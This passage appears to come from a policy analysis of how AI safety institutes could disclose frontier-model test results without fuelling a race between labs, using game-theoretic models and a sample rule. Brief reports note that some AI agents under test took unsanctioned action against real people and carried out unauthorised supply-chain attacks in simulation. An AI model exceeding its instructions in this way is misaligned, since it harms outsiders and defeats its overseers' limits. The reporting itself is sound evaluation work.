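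The 55 per cent rule does badly by this standard. Suppose a lab has heard "wide" 20 times and later learned the truth each time, and it holds back if at least 64.5 per cent of those reports were correct. That threshold equals the rule's long-run accuracy, so by chance the record will fall short in about 42 per cent of cases. The overall chance of restraint is then 0.45, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. If the institute instead reports 30 per cent of close gaps as wide, the record meets the lab's threshold 93 per cent of the time, and the chance of restraint rises to 0.61. The more honest rule therefore produces more restraint when labs have to infer the rule from its record.

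An institute could not count on keeping a rule secret either. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) shows how an analyst can test whether a hidden sender is choosing what a decision-maker learns. The analyst needs to know the decision-maker's payoffs and how often it takes each action in each state. If a lab held back in every wide race and 55 per cent of close ones, its behaviour would fit an institute trying to maximise restraint. If it held back in only 30 per cent of close races, its behaviour would not fit, because such an institute could have got the lab to hold back more often. With so few frontier races, the analyst would struggle to collect enough data, but labs could recognise the rule sooner if former staff described it.

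Some objections remain even when everyone can read the rule. The institute chooses its messages with the labs' decisions in mind, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate, or an insurer setting a premium, may need to know the actual gap. These readers are not deceived, though they have less information than the state holds on their behalf. The institute can reduce the harm by printing the rule and its error rate beside every result, showing the exact scores to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and publishing them once they can no longer affect the race. Until then, citizens have to accept that unelected officials will sometimes know the race is close and report a wide gap.

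## Writing the rule: what to publish, aggregate, delay or withhold

Governments and labs already publish some test results, report others only in vague terms and withhold the rest. These habits work as disclosure rules even if nobody designed them that way, because rivals draw conclusions from both what they see and what is missing.

### What current regimes reveal

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, shows how much detail a result for a named model can contain. To pass, a model had to reach the research part of the network and obtain an administrator's password in scrambled form. AISI had planted no route to it. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity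 simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Engadget confirms that the five-hour time in some press reports was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

Every rival therefore learned at the same moment what OpenAI's models could do and how quickly they were getting cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 89 days by then.

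AISI's May 2024 update covered five models without naming them. Later that year, it published joint evaluations with its American counterpart that named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In April 2026 it compared two competitors' models. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

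In December 2025, between those reports, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Its main charts show the best score so far in each field, and AISI says it does not intend to compare specific models or developers. The newest models covered were from October 2025, about two months before publication.

Labs publish their own threshold labels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cyber security. According to Mathrubhumi, this means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new and potentially far more destructive ones. In its system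 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published comparisons of Chinese models with American ones, covering DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3 in July 2026. An American lab can learn from such a report that its Chinese rival is behind, but it learns little about its American rivals, which are usually closer to it in capability.

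Other results go mainly to officials. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, and publish a summary only if it helps assess or reduce the risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a risk summary when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that aggregates and anonymizes these incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

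| Practice | Who learns what | When |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's named results | Everyone learns which model passed, how fast and at what cost | 89 days after launch for GPT-6 Astra |
| AISI's pooled trends | Everyone learns the best score so far in each field | About two months after the newest model covered |
| Labs' threshold labels | Everyone learns which side of a written line a model is on | Usually at or shortly before release |
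| CAISI's foreign evaluations | Everyone learns how a foreign model compares with American ones | After release |
| EU model reports | The AI Office learns the details of a model's risks | By the time the model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | The state learns of incidents and internal risks; the public gets model summaries and anonymous incident totals | Within days or months for the state; at deployment and yearly for the public |
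| RAISE Act | The state learns of incidents | Within 72 hours, from 2027 |

### The reasons institutes give

AISI does not cite racing as a reason for its publication choices. It keeps its test methods confidential because developers or others could manipulate the tests, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The institute planned to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It left the details of high-risk tasks out of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to prevent misuse. The UK government gave transparency, public understanding and responsible debate as its reasons for publishing that report.

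*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), comes closest to the subject. It lists competitive pressure among the causes of the gaps in understanding between industry, government and the public. It also says that competition law can limit what firms tell each other, and suggests that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". But the mission it sets is to minimise surprise from advances in AI, which is a different aim from restraint. For example, a report that two labs are level would reduce surprise but might also lead both to speed up.

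SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It does not mention racing either. If any of these rules slows a race, it probably does so by accident. For example, protecting a trade secret may also hide a narrow gap between developers.

### Publishing results by name

Publishing every result amounts to full disclosure, which encourages restraint in wide races but does harm if labs would have held back without news.

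The April figures show a second way disclosure can fail. A reader who saw OpenAI at 71.4 per cent and Anthropic at 68.6 per cent would reasonably conclude that the two were almost level, but would also conclude, on weak evidence, that OpenAI was slightly ahead. If the set contained 70 independent tasks, a score near 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 5 points. The 2.8-point difference could easily be chance, yet it gave Anthropic a reason to think it had lost the lead and OpenAI a reason to defend that lead.

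A changed test can also create a false ranking. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will correct the configuration mistake that gave models too good a start, and will test them from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI also plans to test other companies' models. If AISI tested those models only on the corrected version and they took longer than GPT-6.2 Astra, rivals might credit Astra with a lead that came from the mistake. A comparison should therefore use the same version for every model, even if that means retesting the older ones.

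An institute can also name models without ranking them closely. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, so they differ only in their medians, where the newer model was 61 per cent cheaper and almost three times as fast. A rival can use these figures to estimate OpenAI's rate of progress. Defenders need to know that an attack is affordable, but "under $1,000 and within two days", which covers both models' medians, would serve them almost as well. If another company's model later passed at a similar cost, a report in this form would not show which company's model was better.

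### Averages, best scores and labels

An average hides very little when only two labs contribute to it. In the opening example, the scores were 71 and 58, so the average was 64.5. A lab that knows it scored 71 can double the average, subtract 71 and get 58. Labs probably know their own scores, or can estimate them, because an institute that wants them to fix faults has to tell them what it found.

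Rounding helps a little. If the institute rounds the average to the nearest 5 and publishes 65, the lab with 71 can infer only that its rival scored between 54 and 64. That puts the gap between 7 and 17 points, so the lab cannot tell whether the gap exceeds the 10 points that separate close from wide.

Averaging three labs' scores hides each score better. Suppose a third lab scores 60, which makes the average 63. The lab with 71 can work out that the other two average 59, but they might have scored 59 each, or 70 and 48. Its lead over its closest rival could be anywhere from 0 to 12 points. This protection disappears if two labs pool their scores, or if the institute updates the average whenever one lab submits a new model. If the average rises from 63 to 66 after the second lab's submission, anyone who knows about the submission can work out that the lab gained 9 points. An institute should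 therefore update an average only when several scores have changed.

The best-score lines in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* leak information in a different way. A lab that is behind can subtract its own score from the best one and learn exactly how far behind it is, while the leader learns only that nobody has passed it. The follower can also convert the gap into time. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, so a lab whose model managed tasks half as long as the best was about eight months behind. Knowing this might discourage a lab that is far behind or encourage one that is close.

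Pooled results work best when labs would hold back if they knew nothing about the gap. They show governments and the public how fast the field is moving without showing the labs that the gap is small. But pooled results can make the race look more decisive. AISI's 2026 finding that AI agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power could have this effect.

When a lab first uses a threshold label, the label can reveal the model's capability quite precisely. Suppose Critical begins at 70 on some scale and each new model gains about 5 points. If the last model scored below 70 and the new one is labeled Critical, the new model must score between 70 and about 75. Later models may be much stronger and keep the same label, so rivals learn most from the first announcement and less from each one after it. If a model has crossed one threshold but not the next, rivals also learn both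 a lower and an upper limit on its capability.

Publishing dates also lets rivals estimate how fast a developer is advancing. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and announced its first Critical model in September. A rival could infer that the step took about seven months, though the true interval may have been shorter because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution.

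A label can discourage racing by showing distant rivals that they are unlikely to catch up, but it can encourage racing if it also shows that the leader has slowed down. Mathrubhumi reports that the Critical finding led OpenAI to delay public access and introduce new internal containment measures. In the race model with luck, a lab that is well behind gains more from cutting safety when the leader is careful, so the announcement could tempt it to cut safety and try to catch up during the delay. A label is also the lab's own claim until somebody checks it. The Zero Energy results provided a check because, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the two models' behaviour supported OpenAI's rating of both as Critical. That support makes the label more useful to defenders and more convincing to rivals.

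### How long to wait

Labs act on their prior until a delayed result is published, so delay is useful for the same labs as silence. Unlike silence, it also lets everyone check the results later.

The right delay depends on how long a lead lasts. The Decoder reported that the median lead in Epoch's record was about seven weeks. If leads end at a constant rate, which is only a rough assumption, the share of leads still in place after a delay of d weeks is 0.5^(d/7).

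| Delay | Share of leads still in place |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 67% |
| 13 weeks | 28% |
| 26 weeks | 8% |

A one-month delay is too short to hide most leads. Labs still learn roughly where they stand, and those that are close have time to respond. After six months, the result is mostly out of date. Labs can no longer learn from it that they are close, but a leader also can't use it to confirm that it has time to finish its safety work, and a legislator may learn of a danger only after the models have spread.

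A rule should count the delay from the date of testing, because labs control release dates. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time with models before release. Hurried tests have larger errors, so an institute may want to repeat them before publishing. But if it delays only the results that worry it, labs will soon treat every late report as a sign of a close race. A fixed timetable avoids this, though the institute will sometimes have to publish a finding at an awkward moment.

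### What silence reveals

Once readers expect reports, they notice when one is missing. After the Zero Energy report, OpenAI's rivals and customers could reasonably expect results for other companies. Suppose they think that a particular lab's model has an even chance of solving the range, and that within three months the institute would publish 90 per cent of successes but only 30 per cent of failures, which make less interesting news. If three months pass without a report, the chance that the model solved the range is

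(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

If readers instead think that the institute suppresses alarming results, publishing 30 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures, the same silence raises their estimate of the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.875. An institute that doesn't disclose its publishing habits cannot control which of these conclusions rivals reach. In practice, silence may also mean that the lab didn't submit the model, which weakens both conclusions.

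The same problem affects evaluations of foreign models. If CAISI published comparisons only when American models were clearly ahead, a missing report on a new Chinese model would suggest that it had caught up. An American lab might then respond more strongly than if it had seen the actual score.

Confidential filings avoid most of this because nobody outside expects to see them. A rival learns nothing when a lab files its quarterly summary in California, since every large developer has to file one. Filings are therefore a good way to inform officials when labs would hold back if they heard no news. When labs already expect a close race, however, filings do not change that belief, and the state may know that the gap is wide but not use that knowledge to slow anyone down.

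The public part of the system can still leak confidential information. If California's first annual report lists four incidents and a lab reported three of them, it can infer that its rivals reported only one. Journalists might also match an anonymous description to an event they have already covered. At least incident totals reveal more about safety than about which lab is ahead.

### What defenders and other readers need

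People outside the labs also read published results. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, patch vulnerabilities within hours and monitor their networks continuously. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the results do not prove that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

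Almost none of this advice depends on which company is ahead. Defenders need to know what kind of attack has become possible, roughly what it costs, when attackers may get it and which defences were missing from the test. AISI, for example, had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The timing depends partly on open-weight models, which Haigh expected to reach similar abilities during 2027. An institute could publish all of this without naming a model or giving a score.

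It would be unsafe for public institutes to withhold all their findings, because defenders would then have to rely on what developers choose to claim about their products. In its guidance on frontier AI, New Zealand's NCSC relied on Anthropic's own report about Mythos Preview and advised organisations to review their security.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much a head start is worth to defenders. A lab has a new AI model that can both repair and attack software. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. Defenders and attackers then race to find the same flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each round lasts a week, and each step except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on the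 model.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The model's estimates for Mythos Preview give the following times for one flaw.

- Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

With equal access, the attacker is usually ready first. But if the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks, and the defender usually ships first. Users then need about nine more weeks to install the patch. (Attackers can also work backwards from a shipped patch, which this simple sum leaves out.)

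In the model, the best head start for defenders is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two flaws at once. The 24-week head start reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied the estimates. The best length of the head start is less certain than the direction of its effect. Five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, produced the success rates by converting benchmark results into weekly probabilities. Landolt and colleagues also had to assume a value for the loss caused by delay.

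The model also leaves out competition between labs, which is a serious gap here. A 24-week window is more than three times the median lead, so a lab that offered it alone could lose its place to a rival. An easier option for an institute is to give defenders early warning instead of early access. A warning lets them reduce their exposure before the public announcement reaches attackers and rivals, though it does not help them write patches faster.

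Some defenders are also competitors. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers evaluating high-risk capabilities. Microsoft defends much of the world's software, but it also develops AI models and invests in OpenAI. An early warning to such a company should describe the attack but omit the score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, is a useful precedent. It reports that the model found unknown flaws in widely used software, but omits technical details because some of the flaws might still be unpatched.

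Legislators need to know whether a danger exists, how fast it is growing and whether safeguards work. They can learn most of this from a pooled trend. In an open letter to business leaders, British ministers cited AISI's work as an independent assessment and urged companies to plan for a rapid increase in capability over the next year. They did not need to say which developers would cause it. A legislator deciding whether one company deserves closer supervision does need names, but can receive them in confidence.

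Investors have the strongest interest in a ranking of labs, but they are the audience an institute has the least reason to give one to. High scores attract investment, so a small and possibly random lead can give one lab more to spend and its rival a reason to hurry. Any results that name labs should reach all investors at the same time, because anyone who saw them early could trade on them. The public has a stronger claim to information than investors do, because it bears the risk of an accident. Most people would find a plain statement of what models can now do and what safeguards exist more useful than a ranking.

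### Publishing safety results without rankings

An institute can publish much of what it learns about safety across the field without revealing who leads or by how much. For example, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also compared two unnamed models released six months apart and found that breaking the safeguards of one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

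Another option is to publish comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival learns from this that OpenAI's safeguards have improved, so it has less to fear from losing the race to OpenAI. The result would be more persuasive if an institute had run the test.

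Safety results can still reveal capability. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the targets will later install. The finding concerns the model's willingness to exceed its instructions, but a model can only carry out these attacks often if it is good at them. To separate willingness from capability, an institute could first give each model the same attack as an authorised task, then publish only the share of attacks within the model's ability that it attempted without authorisation.

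Deciding whether to publish bad safety results is harder, because a lab that learns its rival is careless has more to fear from losing the race. Withholding them would leave users exposed and remove much of the pressure on the careless lab to improve. A short delay for repairs is a reasonable compromise. The institute can report the fault and the repair together, or the fault alone if the lab misses the deadline.

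Disclosure of incidents that affect outsiders should not wait for that. AISI disclosed an incident in which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an analysis that named Mythos 5. In August, the NCSC issued a more general statement, which UK Defence Journal reports drew security lessons from recent incidents without discussing individual cases. A general statement is enough for most defenders, but people whose systems an agent attacked need the details, and so do other labs that may have the same fault.

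### A sample rule for three labs

The rule below is one possible draft for an institute that tests released and unreleased models from three labs and scores them from 0 to 100. As before, a lead of at least 10 points over the second lab counts as wide.

| Result or provision | Audience | Level of detail | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own scores and faults | That lab | Everything except secret test questions | One week after testing | The lab can repair faults and gains something from submitting |
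| Safeguard strength | Public | Lab's name and a broad band of effort needed to break the safeguards; no methods | 30 days after the lab hears, or at release if earlier | Good safeguards reassure rivals, and the deadline encourages repairs |
| New dangerous capability | National cyber or health authority, for trusted defenders | Type of danger, cost band and missing defences; no lab or score | 48 hours after confirmation | Defenders can prepare without knowing who leads |
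| Public notice of that capability | Public | The same, without details that help attackers | After 12 weeks, or at release if earlier | Defenders get a head start, but nobody can postpone the news indefinitely |
| Capabilities of released models | Public | Pass or fail by name, on one version of the test; no ranking | Two fixed dates a year, including failures and missing models | No single silence stands out |
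| Lead among unreleased models | Labs and public together | Whether the leader is at least 7 points ahead; no names | Four fixed dates a year | The answer can encourage restraint without revealing the exact gap |
| Trend | Public | Best score among models tested at least 26 weeks earlier | Once a year | Few of the leads it reveals still exist |
| Exact scores | Parliamentary committee, then public | Everything except dangerous details | In confidence twice a year; public after two years | Legislators can supervise the labs, and outsiders can audit the institute |
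| Incidents | Those at risk, then public | Cause, harm and remedy; lab's name, but no capability score | At once to those at risk; 15 days for the public | Victims can respond, and other labs can check for the same fault |
| Emergency exception | Anyone able to reduce an imminent danger | The minimum needed to act | Within 24 hours; public notice within 30 days | A timetable should not cost lives |
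| Review | Public | Proposed changes, comments and reasons | Every 12 months | Leads, beliefs and risks change |

The line about unreleased models is aimed most directly at racing and needs the most care. If close gaps are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 points, a mark of 7 groups 30 per cent of them with the wide ones. If close and wide gaps are equally likely, the labs then hold back with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A mark of 4.5 would raise this to 0.775 in theory, but it leaves no room for error. With the 7-point mark, the labs still follow the message if their prior for a wide gap is as low as 0.35, if their private gain from holding back is only 0.30, or if they think the institute follows its rule only 65 per cent of the time. They would not follow it if all three were true at once. The calculation also assumes that one lab's restraint does not make restraint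 less attractive to the others.

If labs put the chance of a wide gap at only 20 per cent, the 7-point mark fails because they race whatever the answer is. The institute should then raise the mark to 10 points, so that a positive answer always means the gap is wide. If labs are already confident enough to hold back without news, the institute should drop the line, because it could only discourage them from holding back. The written rule should include both changes and the evidence that would justify them. Otherwise, officials could use the changes to hide a result they dislike.

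Withholding a model's name provides little anonymity when there are only three labs. If the institute announces that an unnamed model has a new capability, a lab that knows its own model lacks it can be sure that one of the other two has it. This is a reason to notify only defenders at first and to describe the danger in broad terms. The institute should also check each new report against the earlier ones, because a lab can combine an old average, a new label and its own score to infer what no single report reveals.

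The emergency exception can only add information. If officials could also use it to postpone or alter a scheduled report, labs would doubt the whole timetable. If an emergency forces the institute to reveal the exact gap in 5 per cent of cases, the chance of restraint falls only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64. The director and an outside auditor should both have to approve each use of the exception.

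The annual review should check how long leads now last, what labs believed before each report and whether any report allowed them to work out a rival's score. The 26-week delay, for example, is based on a median lead of seven weeks and would be too short if the median rose to 20. Any change to the rule should apply only to models that labs submit after the institute announces the change, since a lab that agreed to testing under one rule will be slow to submit again if the institute publishes its results under another.

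## Testing the rule against other models and experiments

The 7-point mark in the sample rule comes from one example with fixed payoffs. Under other assumptions, the best rule can be a different mark, full publication or silence, and an institute will seldom know which assumptions are right. Before it adopts a rule, it can work out how much the rule would lose under each plausible set of assumptions.

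### How to find a rule's weak points

The check has four steps.

1. Write down every assumption behind the rule, including the labs' prior, their payoffs, what they already know and how far they trust the institute.
2. Change each assumption across the range that informed people find plausible, first alone and then together with others.
3. Record where the preferred disclosure changes, for example from silence to publication.
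4. Choose a rule that never does much worse than the best rule for the case.

The table does this for one lab in the running example. Each row changes one assumption, and the entries give the chance that the lab holds back.

| Case | Silence | Full disclosure | 7-point mark | 4.5-point mark | Best rule for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, even odds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
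| Lab's prior for a wide gap is 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.865 | 1 |
| Lab's prior for a wide gap is 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Private gain from holding back is 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Lab has its own hidden estimate, right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.455 | 0.59 |
| Outside news arrives in the most damaging form | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest loss compared with the best rule | 0.775 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.725 | – |

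The 4.5-point mark is the best rule in the original example but fails completely in three other cases. The 7-point mark has the smallest worst-case loss, but only by a small margin. Full disclosure does better when the lab has good intelligence of its own or when outside news is unhelpful.

*Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a stricter test. The designer first imagines that an opponent gives the labs the most damaging extra information and picks the worst equilibrium. She keeps only the rules with the highest guaranteed payoff, then chooses the one that does best under her own model. In the one-lab example, only full disclosure guarantees a 0.5 chance of restraint, so she chooses it.

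The last case in the table shows why. As with the 45 per cent rule for two labs, outside news can confirm that the gap is wide in just enough races, here 22.7 per cent of the total, to make the lab willing to race in all the others. But an institute that planned only for such leaks would give up much of the restraint it could get from labs in ordinary cases, so the worst case is better treated as one of several to consider.

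### What contest theory says about disclosure

Changing the numbers in one example cannot reveal what the example leaves out. Contest theory uses a different model, in which competitors spend effort to win a prize and the designer decides how much they learn about each other.

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies identical players who arrive in turn and each choose an effort once. Each player's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. The designer decides in advance at which points in the sequence to publish the total effort so far. The results below are for three players, a prize worth 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort.

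| What later players see | First player's effort | Second player's effort | Third player's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| Effort of the first player only | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| All earlier effort | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.167 | 0.789 |

An early player whose effort is visible works harder to discourage later players, who cut back by less than the early player adds. Each extra disclosure therefore raises total effort, and five players who see all earlier efforts put in more in total than 24 who see none. With only two identical players, the total is 0.5 with or without disclosure, because at that level of effort neither discourages the other.

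The sponsor of a research prize would want this extra effort. If effort means speed, an institute that fears racing wants less of it and should keep each lab's spending on speed hidden. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) finds that disclosing nothing also gives the lowest effort by the hardest-working player and the highest total payoff for the players. Whether an institute worries mainly about the fastest lab or about the whole field, it would therefore avoid publishing how much computing power each lab is putting into its next model.

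Test results reveal ability more than effort, and whether to disclose ability depends on who is stronger. In *Information Disclosure in Contests*, Zhang and Zhou (2016) consider two contestants, one of whom privately knows how much it values the prize. The organiser commits to a rule for what to tell the other contestant about that value. A higher value has the same effect as a lower cost of effort, so it can stand for capability. If the value can take only two levels, an organiser who wants the most effort needs to compare only full disclosure and no disclosure.

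Suppose the uninformed lab values the prize at 1 and its rival's value is v. If the institute publishes v, total effort is v/(1 + v). If it says nothing, expected total effort is

E[√v] × E[1/√v] / (1 + E[1/v])

where E is the average over the possible values. The next table assumes that the two values are equally likely.

| Rival's possible values | Total effort if published | Total effort if hidden |
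|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Solving for the turning point shows that silence produces more effort when the geometric mean of the rival's two possible values exceeds the uninformed lab's own value. An institute that wants less racing should therefore hide the rival's capability when the rival might be equal or weaker, and publish it when the rival might be equal or stronger. An uninformed lab that learns its rival is far ahead makes much less effort, and the rival can then reduce its own.

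With three or more possible values, a partly revealing rule can be best. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) notes that Zhang and Zhou found conditions under which every best rule uses each message for at most two values. Under those conditions, complete silence is never best. An institute cannot simply invert such a rule, because a partly revealing rule has no well-defined opposite. It has to solve the problem again with less effort as the goal.

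Reading contest theory in reverse also fails if the effort includes safety work. A rule that lowers total effort might then reduce both speed and safety research, leaving the world no safer. A deeper problem is that Hinnosaar's result holds only if one player's effort discourages effort by the others. If labs instead match each other's speed, publication would reduce racing, because a lab whose pace is visible has a reason to slow down when its rivals will follow. The players in his model also choose only once, whereas labs can speed up or slow down many times before a race ends.

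### Race models from 2026

Some recent race models assume that a lab will slow down if it sees its rival slow down. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, he said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Further progress by the leading firm can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where a firm would want to stop if it thought its rival would go no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

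The ceiling depends on how strongly profits follow the lead. In one of the paper's examples, the modeller can vary how sensitive market shares are to technology. With the other settings the paper uses for its graph, the ceiling is about 1.0 units of progress if shares do not respond to technology, and 3.5 if the sensitivity is 1. Decisiveness has a similar effect in the earlier race model.

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. How much delay is too much depends on trust between the firms. In the paper's main numerical example, continued racing leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time. When both firms are known to be rational, endless racing can be an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive. If a firm instead sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop, the outcomes are as follows.

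| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Always race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 units | May stop, because stopping first can now pay |

The middle range produces the trap described earlier, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. If one unit of time were five years, this range would run from about 2.8 to 12 years. Those figures depend on illustrative settings, but they suggest that an institute able to confirm a pause within weeks would be far below this range and so avoid the trap.

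*Racing to Ruin* does not include an institute, so its implications for disclosure have to be inferred. In its model, the useful thing to disclose is whether a rival has stopped, which the sample rule does not cover. An institute could fill this gap by confirming, within days and with the lab's consent, that a lab has stopped training models above a stated level.

A variation in the paper also reverses the advice to report that models are becoming dangerous. In the main model, such a report should help because higher risk makes firms stop sooner. But if the risk from existing technology continues after firms stop, a higher level of risk prolongs the race because firms have less future profit to protect. Only growth in the risk then gives them a reason to stop. An institute that reports danger should note that its preferred disclosure could change in this case.

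In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe, or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the gap between the leader and the follower and on how bad a catastrophe would be, both states may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower races. In some cases, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust.

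Certainty encourages racing in this model. A simplified calculation shows how. Let two equal states compete for a prize of 1, with nothing for the loser, and let one of them race while the other pauses. If the racer wins with probability P and a catastrophe costs C, racing pays

P × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

while pausing pays 0.5. If racing guarantees victory, the state races unless C is above 2.33. If racing wins only 70 per cent of the time, a cost above 0.90 is enough to deter it.

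This adds to the earlier case for caution about disclosing smooth trends. Evidence that developers cannot control their models should have the opposite effect, since it raises the perceived harm from a catastrophe. Both conclusions are inferences. The first is open to doubt because Roussel and colleagues describe their variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but they explain its effect by the fact that neither state can be sure of winning. A trend report could make superintelligence look more likely without showing either state who would get there first.

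Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model private firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises the results. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of harm grows. Firms may even race when the expected value of success is negative, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path, its competitors slow down too.

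The institute is well placed to check whether a lab is doing the safety work it promised and to publish the answer, and the model supports doing so. The model also gives a reason to be careful with reports on smaller developers. News that several more companies are near the frontier may affect the leaders as the arrival of new competitors would, though the summary does not discuss disclosure. None of the three models includes a coarse message to firms about the gap, so they can suggest additions to the sample rule but cannot confirm its 7-point mark.

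### What people did in an experimental race

Experiments can help show whether competitors match each other's conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

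A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if every choice had been unsafe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would each expect 59 points. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 points in the lowest-risk group, 27 in the middle group and 7 in the highest-risk group.

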